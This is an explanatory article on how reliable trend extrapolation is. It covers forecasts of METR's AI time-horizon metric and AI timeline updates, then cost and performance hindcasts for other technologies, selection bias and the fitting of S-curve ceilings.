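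METR originally extrapolated that the time horizon would reach one month in 2030. If the horizon is one working week in late 2026 and doubles every 3.6 months, it would instead reach one month in about the middle of 2027.

Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is ten times as long as its 80% horizon. If that gap persists, requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% delays the date by another 13 months with a four-month doubling time, or almost two years with a seven-month one. METR says its task suite cannot measure a 99% horizon, which would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

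The doubling time depends on the period measured. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put it at 135 days for 2025 up to August, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. At those rates, 7.4 doublings would take 2.7, 3.7 and 4.2 years respectively.

Short windows also contain few models, and each model's time horizon is estimated with a wide interval. METR's error bars have historically spanned a factor of about two in each direction. If two models released a year apart had independent errors of that size, and their horizons implied a doubling time of 135 days, the 95% interval for the doubling time would run from about three to nine months. The real interval is narrower because both models attempt the same tasks and some of the errors cancel. Even so, one year of data would be a weak reason to abandon the long-run trend.

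In this case, the forecasters who extrapolated from the recent window did better. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon any model would have at the end of the year. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. She chose a median of 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks, and GPT-6 Astra's horizon of a working week is already at the upper end of her range.

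If the original trend had been steep mainly by luck, it should have slowed after people started using it, but it got steeper. This is evidence against the simplest version of the selection criticism. But it is only one trend, and forecasters are still discussing it partly because it continued. If the horizon had stalled in 2025, many of them would probably have switched to another metric.

### The trend inside timeline models

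*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described superhuman AI arriving in 2027, which the forecasters considered the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Several of them now publish regular updates through the AI Futures Project. Their main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that a leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

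*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. He had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He had also reduced the 80% horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one. Newly tested models and METR's enlarged suite also contributed to the change.

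A simple exponential extrapolation shows how much each change could matter. Opus 4.6 has an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, and reaching three working years of 2,000 hours each would take 12.3 doublings. That is 68 months at the old rate and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one working year cuts another six months. The faster rate therefore shortens the forecast by about three times as much as the lower requirement does.

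The published medians are earlier than this calculation suggests because the model allows superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the 10.7 doublings from 70 minutes to one working year take 27 months instead of 43. The horizon would become infinite 40 months from the start, which some people consider reasonable because an AI that could do everything a person can would have no limit on task length. METR says there is little data on how quickly doublings will shorten, and that changing this one parameter can move the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

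By August, the forecasters themselves had concluded that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) objected that nobody knows which horizon, if any, corresponds to an Automated Coder, and that people disagree strongly about superexponential growth. They added two methods, one based on revenue and the other on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers.

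The uplift method extrapolates the uplift minus one. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder. The uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

This method also has a selection problem. A METR study measured an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, but METR thought these figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Starting from 1.2 instead of 2 would delay the Automated Coder by a year. Surveys of Anthropic's employees gave a geometric mean of 4, which Lifland and colleagues thought was probably an overestimate.

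All three methods gave similar dates, which the forecasters found somewhat encouraging. The agreement would be stronger evidence if different people had set the inputs to each method without knowing what dates the other methods implied. The forecasters' overall medians still ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Lifland.

In November the main evidence changed again. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, meaning that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human team without AI. Their biggest reason was METR's estimate that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice the historical rate. This estimate doesn't depend on the tasks in the time-horizon suite, but it concerns only one company, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR redact the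 most compelling evidence.

METR also said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3. Doubling the pace of the original seven-month trend gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, close to METR's November estimate. The full range gives doubling times from 2.3 to 5.4 months, so going from a one-week horizon to a one-month horizon could take anywhere from five to eleven months.

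## Testing trend extrapolation on other technologies

AI has only a few trends long enough to test, but other technologies have cost records going back decades. Researchers have made thousands of forecasts from the earlier data in those records and measured their errors. The results show how fast errors grow as the forecast period gets longer, and how much data it takes to keep them small.

### Forecasting from past dates

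Farmer and Lafond used the yearly costs of 53 technologies that had become cheaper, from transistors and solar panels to beer and industrial chemicals. Their hindcast has five steps:

1. Choose a past year and take only the last m yearly changes in the logarithm of cost.
2. Average those changes to estimate the drift, and take their standard deviation as the volatility.
3. Extend the drift from that year's cost to forecast every later year on record.
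4. Subtract each forecast from the actual log cost and record the error.
5. Move forward one year and repeat.

They mostly used m = 5, so a 20-year record gives 14 starting years and 105 forecasts. The whole collection allowed 8,212 forecasts, 6,391 of them at most 20 years ahead.

The 6,391 forecasts amount to far fewer independent tests, because forecasts from neighbouring years share most of their data. Long records also produce many more forecasts than short ones. The longest, 79 years of data on US milk, accounts for 1,270 of the forecasts, and only nine technologies have records long enough for a 20-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond found that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. To allow for the overlaps, they simulated many datasets with the same record lengths, drifts and volatilities, ran the same hindcast on each, and compared the real errors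 with the simulated ones.

### A random walk instead of a fixed line

The usual way to extrapolate is to fit a straight line to log cost and treat each year's deviation as temporary noise. Farmer and Lafond used a random walk with drift, in which this year's log cost equals last year's plus the drift plus a random shock:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

In a random walk, each shock permanently shifts the path. Suppose a product's cost usually falls by 10% a year, but a materials shortage has left it 30% above its long-run line. The fixed line predicts that the cost will be back on the line by next year, whereas the random walk predicts a 10% fall from the current cost. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) fitted a line to solar electricity costs up to 2009. Costs had risen in the last few years of the data, so the forecast starts with a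 sharp drop.

The two models also imply different forecast errors. If a forecaster knows the fixed line exactly, a forecast for 20 years ahead is as accurate as one for next year. In a random walk, shocks accumulate, so errors grow the further ahead the forecast is, even when the forecaster knows the drift exactly. Farmer and Lafond found the random walk more accurate on average, especially for forecasts a short time ahead. Most of their series were too short to test directly whether shocks are permanent, so the main evidence for the random walk is that it forecasts well.

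### How the error grows

Let μ̂ be the estimated drift and τ the forecast distance in years. The forecast is y(T) + μ̂τ, and its error has two parts:

error = τ(μ − μ̂) + (sum of the next τ shocks)

Each yearly change has variance K², where K is the volatility. The estimate μ̂ averages m such changes, so its variance is K²/m, and multiplying by τ turns this into K²τ²/m. The τ future shocks add a variance of K²τ. Past and future shocks are independent in this model, so the variances add up:

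error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ inside the brackets represents future surprises, which no amount of past data can remove. The τ²/m represents uncertainty about the drift, which shrinks as the record gets longer. The two terms are equal when τ = m, so when a forecast covers a longer period than its data, most of its error comes from not knowing the drift.

For example, with K = 0.3 and m = 5, the standard deviation at five years is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95 in natural logarithms, a factor of about 2.6. At ten years it is 0.3 × √30, a factor of about 5.2. The table shows one standard deviation as a factor for the same volatility. The last two columns use Farmer and Lafond's adjustment for shocks that partly carry over from one year to the next.

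| Forecast distance | Independent shocks, 5 yearly changes | Independent shocks, 16 yearly changes | Carry-over, 5 yearly changes | Carry-over, 16 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 5 years | 2.6 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 5.2 | 3.4 | 8.5 | 5.0 |
| 20 years | 20 | 7.5 | 51 | 15 |

These factors apply when the forecaster knows K. A forecaster who estimates K from the same m changes will sometimes get a value that is much too low, which makes the forecast look more certain than it is. To allow for this, Farmer and Lafond divided each error by its estimated standard deviation and compared the results with a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom, which has wider tails than a normal distribution. With five changes, a 95% interval extends 2.78 standard deviations each way instead of 1.96. At an estimated volatility of 0.3, the five-year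 interval then covers a factor of about 14 in each direction, compared with about 6 under the normal distribution.

### What the forecasts showed

The real errors grew with distance as the formula predicts, but their average square was about twice what independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond explained the difference with autocorrelation, meaning that one year's surprise partly repeats in the next. In their extended model, the yearly change is μ + v(t) + θv(t − 1), where v(t) is the new surprise and θ is the share of the previous year's surprise that carries over. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the errors. For long records and distances, this multiplies the error variance by (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), or about 1.9.

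They chose 0.63 because it fitted the errors, so the match in overall size is not an independent test. The match in shape is better evidence, since a single value worked at 20 different forecast distances. But when they estimated θ from each technology's own record, the weighted average was only 0.25, and a statistical test rejected that value as too low to explain the errors. The autocorrelation parameter may therefore reflect other problems, such as drifts that change over time. For a forecaster, autocorrelation is mainly a reason to widen the error range, since using it to adjust the forecast itself improved accuracy by only a few percent, even one year ahead.

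Forecast errors fell as the window m rose from 4 to 16, roughly as they would if drift and volatility stayed constant. The main comparison stopped at 16 because less than a third of the technologies had enough data for a longer window. The drop in errors is fairly strong evidence against fitting only the last few years by default, since older data would have made the forecasts worse if drift had changed a lot every few years.

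Farmer and Lafond's forecasts showed no significant bias up to 11 years ahead, though costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted at longer horizons. From 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, they estimated a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. Their central forecast was that prices would fall by a factor of about 5.5 between 2013 and 2030, with a 5% chance that prices would be higher in 2030 than in 2013.

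### Faster technologies are more volatile

The technologies that improved fastest also had the most irregular progress. Farmer and Lafond fitted a straight line to the relationship:

volatility = 0.02 + 0.76 × (yearly fall in log cost)

Technologies that improved faster also had more volatile progress, and the rate of improvement explained 87% of the variation in volatility. The researchers knew of no reason to expect this in advance. They suggest that investors may be trading risk against return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations. Some of the pattern could come from leaving out technologies without a statistically significant improvement, because that rule removes slow, volatile ones. But the rule can't explain why the collection has no fast, steady technologies, since it would not remove them.

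A capability metric that doubles every seven months has a drift of 1.19 a year in natural logarithms, faster than any technology in the study (DNA sequencing came closest, at 0.84). If the straight line relating volatility (K) to drift still held at that speed, the metric's volatility would be about 0.92. A curve that Farmer and Lafond fitted to the same data on logarithmic scales gives about 0.57. With five yearly changes of data and independent shocks, the central forecast for three years ahead would be 35-fold growth, and one standard deviation of forecast error would be a factor of 3.5 to 7.5, depending on the fit. Because the study tracked costs rather than capabilities, these figures are a rough guide for someone whose own series is too short to give a reliable K.

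Errors in forecast dates depend less on how fast a technology improves than errors in forecast levels do. A level error of a given size corresponds to less time on a fast trend, because the trend covers the difference sooner. In the example above, one standard deviation equals about 13 to 20 months of progress. The volatility of milk's cost is about 0.02 and that of DNA sequencing's is 0.83, but each is close to the technology's own drift. A cost forecast would therefore have a far larger error for DNA sequencing than for milk, but the dates at which the two reach their forecast levels would be about equally uncertain.

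The link between speed and volatility also strengthens the case for shrinkage. In the earlier example, all 20 metrics were equally volatile, and a forecaster kept 0.56 of the steepest metric's lead over the average. If the steepest metric were twice as volatile, the variance of its estimated slope would quadruple, and the forecaster should keep only 0.24 of the lead.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

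Extrapolating log cost against time is a generalised form of Moore's law, which originally described the number of transistors on a chip. The main alternative is Wright's law, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It links cost to cumulative production x instead of the date:

log cost = a − w × log x

Every doubling of cumulative production therefore cuts the cost by the same percentage. For solar panels, w is about 0.38, so each doubling cuts the cost by 23%.

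Nagy and colleagues tested six such rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. Besides Moore's and Wright's laws, they tried Wright's law with a one-year lag, Goddard's rule (which uses annual production), and two rules that combine predictors. They fitted each rule to all the data before a given year, forecast the later years, and repeated this for every possible starting year. They started the forecasts for Moore's and Wright's laws from the fitted line instead of the last observed cost.

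Nagy and colleagues dropped Nordhaus's rule, which combines time with cumulative production, because it fitted past data well but made such large and inconsistent forecast errors. The other five rules produced 37,745 forecast errors. Nagy and colleagues modelled the square root of the absolute error in log₁₀ cost as a linear function of the number of years ahead being forecast, starting between 0.16 and 0.19 and rising by 0.024 to 0.028 per year. At the midpoints of these ranges, a typical forecast is off by a factor of about 1.5 at ten years and about 3 at 20. These errors are smaller than those in the table because most of the technologies are much steadier than the example with K = 0.3.

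Wright's law made the most accurate forecasts, with Moore's law slightly behind at long horizons. Goddard's rule was worse at short horizons, and the rule combining annual and cumulative production was worse at long ones. But the errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so someone setting the width of an error range should pay more attention to how volatile the series is than to which rule to use.

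Moore's law and Wright's law perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g and cost falls exponentially at rate μ, substituting one equation into the other gives Wright's law with exponent w = μ/g. Nagy and colleagues found that the measured values of w closely matched this ratio.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress*, ran the five-change hindcast on 51 technologies. Their Wright's law forecasts used actual future production, but were still only slightly better than the Moore's law forecasts. They explain that this is because cumulative production is much smoother than annual production. If production grows by about 10% a year, cumulative production is less than a quarter as volatile as annual production, which makes its path hard to tell apart from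 a plain time trend.

Most AI forecasts put the date on the horizontal axis, as Moore's law does. The hindcasts support that choice when inputs grow at a steady rate, but provide little evidence about what happens when they don't. For solar panels, both laws predict that costs will fall by about 11% a year if production keeps growing as before. If the growth rate of cumulative production halved, Wright's law would predict a fall of about 6% a year, while Moore's law would still predict 11%. Annual production rarely fell much in Nagy and colleagues' data, so these studies cannot show which law would predict costs better in a slump. The record of Moore's law is therefore weak support for extrapolating AI trends by date if spending on AI computing is expected to slow.

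### Accurate levels can still give poor dates and budgets

In an earlier test, *Forecasting technology costs via the Learning Curve* (Alberth, 2007) applied Wright's law to 12 technologies. It produced up to 130 forecasts for one doubling of cumulative production, which usually took two to six years. The errors in log cost were roughly symmetrical around zero, but in money terms, average costs were higher than the forecasts. If a forecast of $1 is equally likely to be too high or too low by a factor of two, the actual cost will be 50 cents or $2, with an average of $1.25. Extending a logarithmic trend therefore forecasts the median, and anyone who needs an average has to adjust the forecast upward.

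Alberth also tried giving each year's data 10% or 20% more weight than the previous year's. This generally reduced the bias, but it made the errors more spread out in all but the shortest forecasts. Relying on recent data has the same drawback in Farmer and Lafond's formula, where a smaller m makes the estimate of the drift less certain.

Forecasts of when a technology would cross a threshold could be much worse than forecasts of its cost. Alberth estimated how much extra money Brazil would have to spend on ethanol before it became as cheap as petrol. The estimates were wrong by more than a factor of ten until about 70% of the money had been spent. When a cost curve approaches a threshold at a shallow angle, a small change in slope moves the crossing point a long way. Many AI forecasts also give a date for reaching a threshold, so a good record of predicting scores does not guarantee accurate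 dates.

### Experts and models

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared trend extrapolation with expert elicitation, in which researchers ask specialists for a range of future costs. For the extrapolation, they used four models based on Moore's or Wright's law. They checked the forecasts against the 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The forecasts reached at most ten years ahead.

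The models' 5th-to-95th-percentile ranges contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' did. A summary from the climate research centre CMCC, *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, adds that the models' medians were closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies. The experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models for the 2030 costs of ten technologies, even though the experts' earlier ranges had been too narrow.

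Both approaches produced median forecasts above the actual cost for five of the six technologies. They therefore underestimated progress, whereas the selection criticism of AI trends predicts that extrapolation will overestimate it. Meng and colleagues think the likely cause of the underestimates was structural change across the energy sector, driven by widespread policies and by social and market forces. Because the technologies share an industry and the test used a single end year, the five misses may amount to only one or two independent surprises. This makes them weak evidence that extrapolation usually underestimates progress, though they are good evidence that a common shock can shift a whole group of trends at once.

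Experts have made large errors in the other direction too. Farmer and Lafond note that forecasts of US nuclear power costs were too low by a factor of about three for several decades.

Experts may be more useful when researchers ask them about the technology instead of its future cost. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2024 study in which Sievert and colleagues had experts rate how complex a design was and how much customisation it needed, then matched those ratings to past rates of cost reduction for similar technologies. For concentrated solar power, onshore wind and solar panels, the resulting ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is a promising result from three cases, and the method suits technologies too new to have a trend.

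Most of these tests use costs, but capability metrics measure performance. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of extrapolation methods, describes a test closer to AI benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues fitted Moore's law to the transistor counts of processors from 1970 to 2014, and every count from 2014 to 2018 fell within their prediction intervals. But the test covers only four years after a single starting date, and prediction intervals can contain every result because they are too wide.

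### Applying the method to AI metrics

METR's time-horizon trend goes back to 2019, which gives about seven yearly changes, but many benchmarks last only two or three years. With the same volatility, a three-year forecast from two years of data has a standard deviation about a third larger than one from seven years. Volatility is even harder to estimate. With three yearly changes, a 95% interval extends 4.3 standard deviations each way, and with two it extends 12.7, which is too wide to be useful.

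Plotting AI releases monthly instead of yearly solves only part of this problem. More frequent points help to estimate volatility, but not drift. The average change over a period depends only on its first and last values, because everything in between cancels out:

μ̂ = [y(T) − y(T − m)] / m

If capabilities follow a random walk, fifty models released over two years give little more information about the long-run drift than the first and last models alone.

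The evidence for long windows conflicts with METR's case, where forecasters who used the recent, faster trend did better in 2026. One success is weak evidence against results from dozens of technologies, but it comes from the series that people want to forecast. A reasonable compromise is to give weight to both slopes and use an error range wide enough to cover both.

The random walk ignores measurement error by treating the latest value as exact. With METR's usual error bars, independent errors at the two ends of a five-year record would give a three-year forecast a standard deviation of a factor of about 1.8, even if the true horizon grew at a steady rate. Some of this error would cancel if the measurements shared tasks. Measurement errors are also temporary, unlike the shocks in a random walk, so when they are large, a forecaster should start somewhere between the latest value and the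 fitted line.

Scores with a ceiling need another scale, because a score of 60% that grows by a fifth each year would pass 100% in the third year. Log-odds avoid this, but they make volatility depend on the score. A change of two percentage points is about 0.08 in log-odds around a score of 50% and about 0.7 around 97%, so noise that hardly mattered in the middle of the scale can dominate the estimate of K near the top. Frontier trends also violate the assumption of normally distributed shocks, because they cannot fall.

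Nagy and colleagues accepted a technology only if its unit of measurement, such as a kilowatt-hour of electricity, had kept the same function for at least ten years. Farmer and Lafond included televisions, whose quality improved enormously, and they expect that better units would have made their forecasts more accurate. AI metrics change more often and more abruptly. METR enlarged its task suite twice in 2026, and enlarging the suite can shift the measured horizon even when the models stay the same. A forecaster should score the same models on both versions of the suite and remove the difference before estimating drift or volatility.

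Stitched indices also complicate hindcasts, because analysts re-estimate the capabilities of older models when they add new benchmarks and models. If someone hides the last two years of today's index and forecasts them from the rest, they are using information that nobody had at the time. A fair hindcast has to rebuild the index from only the scores available on the starting date.

Pooling short records is also less effective in AI. Farmer and Lafond could do it because beer, transistors and acrylic fibre mostly have separate shocks. Scores on AI benchmarks tend to jump together, so a hindcast on 50 benchmarks may contain only a few independent tests.

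## Which technologies the tests left out

Hindcasts on other technologies are good evidence that trends tend to continue, but those technologies weren't a random sample. Farmer and Lafond searched the literature for cost series and chose them mainly by availability. After removing near-duplicates, they had 66 technologies, and they kept the 53 whose costs had fallen significantly.

Both steps could favour technologies that went on improving. A product that never became cheap enough to sell leaves no long series of prices, so it cannot be among the 66. The chemical series end by 1972 because they come from a book published that year by the Boston Consulting Group, which had popularised the idea that costs fall as producers gain experience. Chemicals and metals make up 39 of the 53 technologies. Many of them use oil or gas as a raw material, and their records end just before the price of oil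 roughly quadrupled in late 1973 and early 1974, which would have tested their trends severely.

### The 13 technologies that failed

Farmer and Lafond ran a one-sided t-test on each technology's full cost record, comparing the average yearly change in log cost with the variation around it. They dropped technologies that did not show a statistically significant fall in cost at the 10% level. Thirteen failed, including nuclear electricity, crude oil, petrol, corn and refined sugar. Six of the ten energy series failed, and the four that passed were geothermal power, two kinds of solar power and Danish wind turbines.

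The table compares the groups using the drift, volatility and length that Farmer and Lafond list for each series. The last column gives the number of forecasts possible for each group when each forecast uses five yearly changes.

| Group | Median yearly fall in log cost | Mean yearly fall | Median volatility | Possible forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 kept | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 8,212 |
| 13 dropped | 0.01 | under 0.01 | 0.07 | 1,717 |
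| All 66 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 9,929 |

Restoring the 13 dropped technologies lowers the median rate of improvement only from about 7% a year to 6%. Their costs had hardly fallen, though they were typically no more erratic than the others.

The difference in drift does not by itself make the hindcasts look too accurate, because each forecast extends the technology's own trend. If a price has always been flat, the forecast will be flat too, and may be quite good. The method may not have failed badly even on nuclear power. Nuclear power's cost rose by an average of 0.13 a year in log terms over a 20-year record, so an extrapolation from most starting years would probably have predicted further increases. The more serious problem is that the test used the whole record, including the years that the hindcasts were meant to predict.

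### Choosing on the future as well as the past

Suppose a technology's log cost falls by 0.10 a year for ten years and then rises by 0.05 a year for another ten, with year-to-year noise of 0.07 throughout. After the first decade, the technology easily passes the t-test, and a forecaster who extends the trend for ten years predicts a further fall of 1.0. The log cost instead rises by 0.5, so the forecast cost is too low by a factor of about 4.5. But over the full 20 years, the average fall is only 0.025 a year, too small to pass the test. The sample therefore omits the technology, and with it one of the worst forecast failures. This is a look-ahead problem, meaning that the choice of cases depends on information from after the forecast date.

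The rule would also remove the opposite history, where the cost rises for ten years and then falls for ten. A forecast made halfway through that record would be far too pessimistic. Whether the look-ahead hides more forecasts that were too optimistic or too pessimistic therefore depends on which history is more common. Promising starts that stalled may well outnumber late recoveries, because people tend to notice technologies that have begun to improve.

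The look-ahead can mislead a forecaster even if no trend changes. Suppose every technology's cost has a true drift of −0.05 a year and a volatility of 0.10, and a forecaster keeps only the technologies that improved significantly over the past ten years. Their measured falls will average about 0.070 a year, because the rule favours technologies whose costs happened to fall faster than the true drift. Over the next ten years, their costs fall by only 0.05 a year on average, so the final costs are typically about 22% higher than forecast.

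Now suppose a researcher applies the same rule to the full 20 years before running the hindcast. The surviving technologies were lucky in both decades, with costs falling by an average of about 0.057 a year in each, so the forecasts show no average bias. This result doesn't show that forecasts will be unbiased for someone who has to choose trends from past data alone.

The remedy is to repeat the selection at every starting year, using only data up to that year. Forecasts made in 1980 would then include a technology that had improved until 1980, whatever happened to it later. The test would keep technologies that later stalled, and would therefore capture the regression to the mean that follows from picking technologies that had recently improved.

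Farmer and Lafond's forecasts more than 11 years ahead were slightly too optimistic, which is some sign of a problem. This is weak evidence about technology in general, because only nine technologies remained in the 20-year forecasts. Including corn and refined sugar, which each have 34 years of data, would have raised the number of technologies to 11. Choosing technologies by their full record can hide forecasts that overshot, so the true bias may be larger than the measured one, though the measured bias could also come from a few mature industries slowing down.

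The researchers checked whether their results depended on the choice of technologies. They removed a random half of the 53, repeated this 10,000 times, and found that forecast errors grew with forecast distance in much the same way. This is good evidence that a handful of unusual series did not produce the pattern. But the check did not test the effect of leaving out the 13, because every random half came from the technologies that had already passed.

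### A near-census of patented technologies

Researchers can use patents to list technologies whether or not anyone has recorded their progress. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2020) sorts about 5.1 million US patents granted between 1976 and 2015 into domains, which are groups of inventions that serve the same function and draw on the same body of knowledge.

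The researchers formed the domains by pairing every class in an American patent classification system with every class in an international one. Each pair was a possible domain, made up of the patents that belonged to both classes. They discarded pairs that shared fewer patents than chance would produce. They then assigned each remaining patent to the largest pair it belonged to and kept the pairs with at least 100 patents. This left 1,757 domains containing 97.14% of the patents.

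The researchers predicted how fast each domain improves by measuring how central its patents are in the network of patent citations. A patent is central if it often lies on the citation paths that connect other patents. Older patents and those in busy fields have more chances to be central, so the researchers compared each patent's centrality with its centrality in 1,000 randomly rearranged networks. The rearrangements preserved the number and age of each patent's citations and the share that stayed within its field.

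They then fitted a straight line between average centrality and the logarithm of the improvement rate for 30 technologies with measured rates, and used it to predict the rates for all 1,757 domains. In the earlier work that developed the method, a similar measure of centrality had a correlation of 0.8 with the log rate, so it accounted for about 64% of the variation in the log rate among the 30 technologies.

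The predicted improvement rates average 19.2% a year, but more than 60% of domains fall below 12.5% and 82.7% fall below 25%. Only 201 domains, or 11.4%, exceed the 36.5% that Singh, Triulzi and Magee estimate for integrated circuits. The 20 fastest domains all involve software, while the slowest include candles, hammocks and clothes hangers.

The extreme rates are less dependable than the overall pattern. The fastest domain in the 2020 paper is computer network management, at 228.8% a year. MIT News' *A comprehensive study of technological change*, which describes later results from the same project, lists a different software domain as the fastest, at 216%.

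The share of fast technologies also depends on whether one counts domains or patents. Among the 50 domains with the most patents, 19 improve faster than integrated circuits, and those 19 alone contain almost a fifth of all the patents. A patent drawn at random is therefore much more likely to come from a fast-improving domain than the 11.4% figure suggests. Both ways of counting are valid, but to judge how unusual a steep trend is, a forecaster has to decide whether a domain like hammocks should count as much as one like computer networks.

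Farmer and Lafond's sample has a smaller share of very fast technologies than this list. Only four of their 66 cost series fell by more than 0.365 a year in log terms: transistors, computer memory, hard drives and DNA sequencing. Costs and performance are different measures, so the shares are only roughly comparable. But the sample contains no software, where the patent method finds most of the fastest progress. The hindcasts may therefore have left out technologies that resemble AI as well as technologies that stalled.

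The list of domains is nearly complete, but its rates are predictions. Researchers had measured progress in technologies covering less than 15% of US patents, and Singh, Triulzi and Magee say that suitable measurements rarely exist for software or clinical medicine. The high rates for software therefore come from a formula fitted mostly to other technologies. If technologies with good records differ from those without them, the formula will extend that selection effect to all 1,757 domains. The list also omits more than 11,000 smaller groups, which together hold only about 2.3% of the patents, though some may contain important new technologies.

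Supply Side Liberal's *What the Typical Rate of Improvement in Various Technologies Means for the Future* (2021), a post on an economics blog, suggests checking the predictions by choosing domains at random and studying their progress in detail. A random sample of 100 would give the share of domains that improve faster than integrated circuits to within about six percentage points. It would also show whether the formula's predictions are too high or too low for kinds of technology nobody had measured. The work would be slow, since each domain needs a performance measure that means the same thing over many years.

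### When the missing cases are the fast ones

Selection can make forecasts too low as well as too high. Baumgärtner, Way and colleagues (2024), in *The need for better statistical testing in data-driven energy technology modeling*, name data selection bias, overfitting and ad hoc assumptions as common reasons for unreliable forecasts of energy technologies. Several of their examples concern supposed limits to the growth of solar and wind power.

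Suppose an analyst estimates how fast a new energy source can grow by looking at older ones, and the fastest in the sample grew by 15% a year. Using that rate as a limit allows output to quadruple in a decade. World solar generation grew by an average of 32% a year for about 45 years, which multiplies output by 16 every decade. A sample with few fast technologies would make solar's actual growth look impossible. Anyone who judges an AI trend by how rarely other technologies have grown as fast should check whether the comparison group could have included a similar case.

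Other forecasts of limits came from fitting an S-curve to the technology's own record. The usual choice is the logistic function:

x(t) = L / [1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))]

Here L is the ceiling, k is the early growth rate and t₀ is the date when the technology reaches half its ceiling. While x is far below L, growth is almost exponential, so the early data contain very little information about L.

*Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025), a thesis that includes the 2024 paper, shows how inaccurate logistic fits can be. The researchers fitted logistic curves to solar and wind data up to various dates between 2005 and 2019. For solar, some of the fitted ceilings were as low as a quarter of a terawatt, about a sixth of the capacity that existed when they wrote, and others were too high to fit on the chart. All the published solar forecasts they compared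 were too low.

In one of those forecasts, published in 2017 using data up to 2015, Hansen and colleagues predicted that solar and wind capacity would level off at about 1.8 terawatts in 2030. By 2023, the world had installed 2.4 terawatts. For wind, some fits made before 2012 were too high and others too low. Growth then slowed until 2019, and curves fitted in those years projected the slowdown forward to a ceiling, so they substantially underestimated growth after 2020.

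This last error is mainly overfitting, since a curve with three free parameters can fit a few years of noisy data very closely. Singh, Triulzi and Magee similarly observe that short stretches of a noisy exponential performance trend can look like S-curves that do not hold up over the long term. Combining models may not help either. Baumgärtner discusses a 2022 forecast that took a weighted average of four types of S-curve, and warns that averaging cannot remove a bias that all the models share.

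Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend testing such methods on technologies that have already matured, where the right answer is known. With mobile phones, for example, a researcher can fit the curve to only the early years of a country's subscription data, then compare the predicted ceiling with the level at which subscriptions eventually settled. Repeating this for many countries and technologies would show how often a method predicts a ceiling too early. A close fit to the early years would not show this, because curves with very different ceilings can fit those years almost equally well.

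### Why fitted ceilings come out too low

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, found that standard fitting methods underestimate a curve's ceiling on average. The bias can persist even after a technology has completed 30% of its curve, and the estimates vary widely between fits.

Discarding fits that imply no ceiling can add to the bias. On a logistic curve, the growth rate g falls in a straight line as the level x rises, so the ceiling is L = x × k / (k − g), where k is the initial growth rate. If a technology started out growing by 30% a year and now grows by 27%, its ceiling is ten times its current level. If the estimate of current growth has a standard error of six percentage points, about 31% of estimates will be above 30% and imply no ceiling. An analyst who is looking for a limit will probably reject those fits. The median ceiling among the rest is about 5.6 times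 the current level, a little over half the true figure.

Wagenvoort's correction uses a parametric bootstrap, which measures a method's bias by running it on simulated data with known answers. In outline, it works as follows:

1. Fit an S-curve to the real data and estimate its growth rate, noise and ceiling.
2. Simulate many records from a curve with that growth rate and noise and a known ceiling.
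3. Fit each simulated record with the same method and compare the estimated ceiling with the known one.
4. Adjust the original estimate for the typical error.

If simulations with a ceiling of 100 produce an average estimate of 60, a forecaster has reason to correct an estimate of 60 from the real data to about 100. The correction works because the estimates of growth and noise are approximately unbiased even when the estimate of the ceiling is biased. For solar power and electric vehicles, the corrected estimates pointed to sustained further growth.

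The correction assumes that the technology follows the chosen type of curve. Wagenvoort examined 120 historical growth records and found that they were systematically asymmetric, unlike the logistic function, and that a more flexible curve predicted them better. Forecasts based on that curve put median solar generation in 2050 at about 80 petawatt-hours a year, above nearly all the scenarios in the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, but wind at only about 5, below many of them. The 90% range for solar runs from 13 to 470, a factor of 36. That width is realistic, because the early part of a curve is a poor guide to where it ends.

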